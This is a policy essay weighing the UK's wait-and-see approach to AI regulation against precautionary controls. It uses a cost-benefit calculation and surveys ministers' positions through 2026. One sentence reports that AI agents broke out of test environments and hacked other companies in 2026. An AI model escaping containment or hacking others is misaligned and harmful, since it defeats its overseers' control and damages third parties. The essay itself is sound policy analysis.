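Lesh's preference for dealing with problems "as they arise" makes sense when people can repair the harm. Suppose a bank's AI model rejects borrowers who should have qualified. A regulator finds out, the bank compensates them and corrects the model, and the next rule is better because it is informed by what went wrong. A rule written in advance might have targeted the wrong thing. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the timing of regulation as a dilemma, because governments that act too soon can get stuck with ineffective policies and governments that wait can leave people exposed to serious risks.

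Waiting to impose controls fails when the first harm is permanent or too large to recover from, as extinction would be. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model is a less extreme case, since it may do no damage for months but is irreversible from the first day. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy.

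A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Lesh's own argument, helps to show when a precaution is worthwhile. Let B be the benefits that people lose through delay, and L the loss from a catastrophe. A control that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by d prevents a loss of d × L on average. It is worthwhile if d × L is greater than B, or equivalently if d is greater than B/L.

Suppose a control costs Britain £40 billion, slightly more than the £38 billion a year that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives as the upper estimate of what AI could add to national output. If the catastrophe would cost £4 trillion, more than a year of national output, B/L is 1%, so the control must lower the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. That is hard if the risk was only 2%, because the control would have to remove more than half of it. If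 the catastrophe would cost £40 trillion, the control need only lower the probability by more than a tenth of a point.

An unlikely catastrophe can justify an expensive rule, so Lesh could not settle the matter by calling extinction implausible. But a large enough L makes almost any rule seem worthwhile, even a useless one, so a rule's supporters still have to show that it lowers the risk. Lesh's point about China is best understood as a claim about d. If a pause handed the lead to less careful developers, d would be negative and the pause would do harm even if the danger was real. B would also be far smaller for a few weeks of testing than for a licence that takes a year.

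"As they arise" is also ambiguous. It could mean waiting until AI has done damage, or acting once there is good evidence of a specific danger. On the second meaning, Lesh's principle would already allow rules about containment, because agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies in 2026.

### British policy since the summit

Ministers have so far stayed close to what Lesh wanted. In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. After Labour won the 2024 election, the City AM article *Sunak missed the mark on AI* expected the party's promised bill to appear in that July's King's Speech, but the government did not introduce one. In February 2026 the peer Chris Holmes, who had proposed his own AI bill, complained in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*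 that ministers had published neither a draft nor a consultation.

The size of the British market is one reason to hesitate over precautionary controls. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) warned in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that companies might leave Britain rather than meet a requirement they do not face elsewhere, which is close to Lesh's fear of Britain becoming a backwater. They still recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI.

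Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, takes the danger more seriously than Lesh did, but he has not brought forward an AI bill. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 30 November Burnham told MPs that international principles should come first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027 and has no timetable for a British law.

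In October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models. The first objection is about accountability, which Lesh also found lacking in the competition regulator's new powers.

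Then on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not be a legal duty. The head of MI6 had just called for such testing to become normal, but Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, Constantin reported. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) describes him defending the system of existing regulators that Lesh had praised in the 2023 white paper. His position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers want the power to demand tests but do not intend to use it routinely.

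Lesh forecast that Britain would become a backwater if it overregulated AI, a prediction that remains untested. Even without overregulation, Britain is far behind the United States. Roupakia's *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (2026) puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, a gap far larger than the difference between the two economies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) even says that Britain hosts no frontier laboratory, although Google DeepMind, which Lesh named as a British strength, is based in London. Light regulation has not been enough to close the gap, though stricter rules might have widened it.

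The argument about access now matters more than the one about investment. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie accepts that a powerful model can help a country defend itself, but he thinks this is less true of dangers like engineered viruses, where attack is easier than defence. He would keep the AI Security Institute separate from any new regulator, and limit what the two could share, to protect the institute's relationship with developers. Reynolds's fear is still reasonable, because a company could decide that Britain is not worth the trouble. But British users lost Fable in June 2026 because of an order from Washington, when Britain had no frontier AI law.
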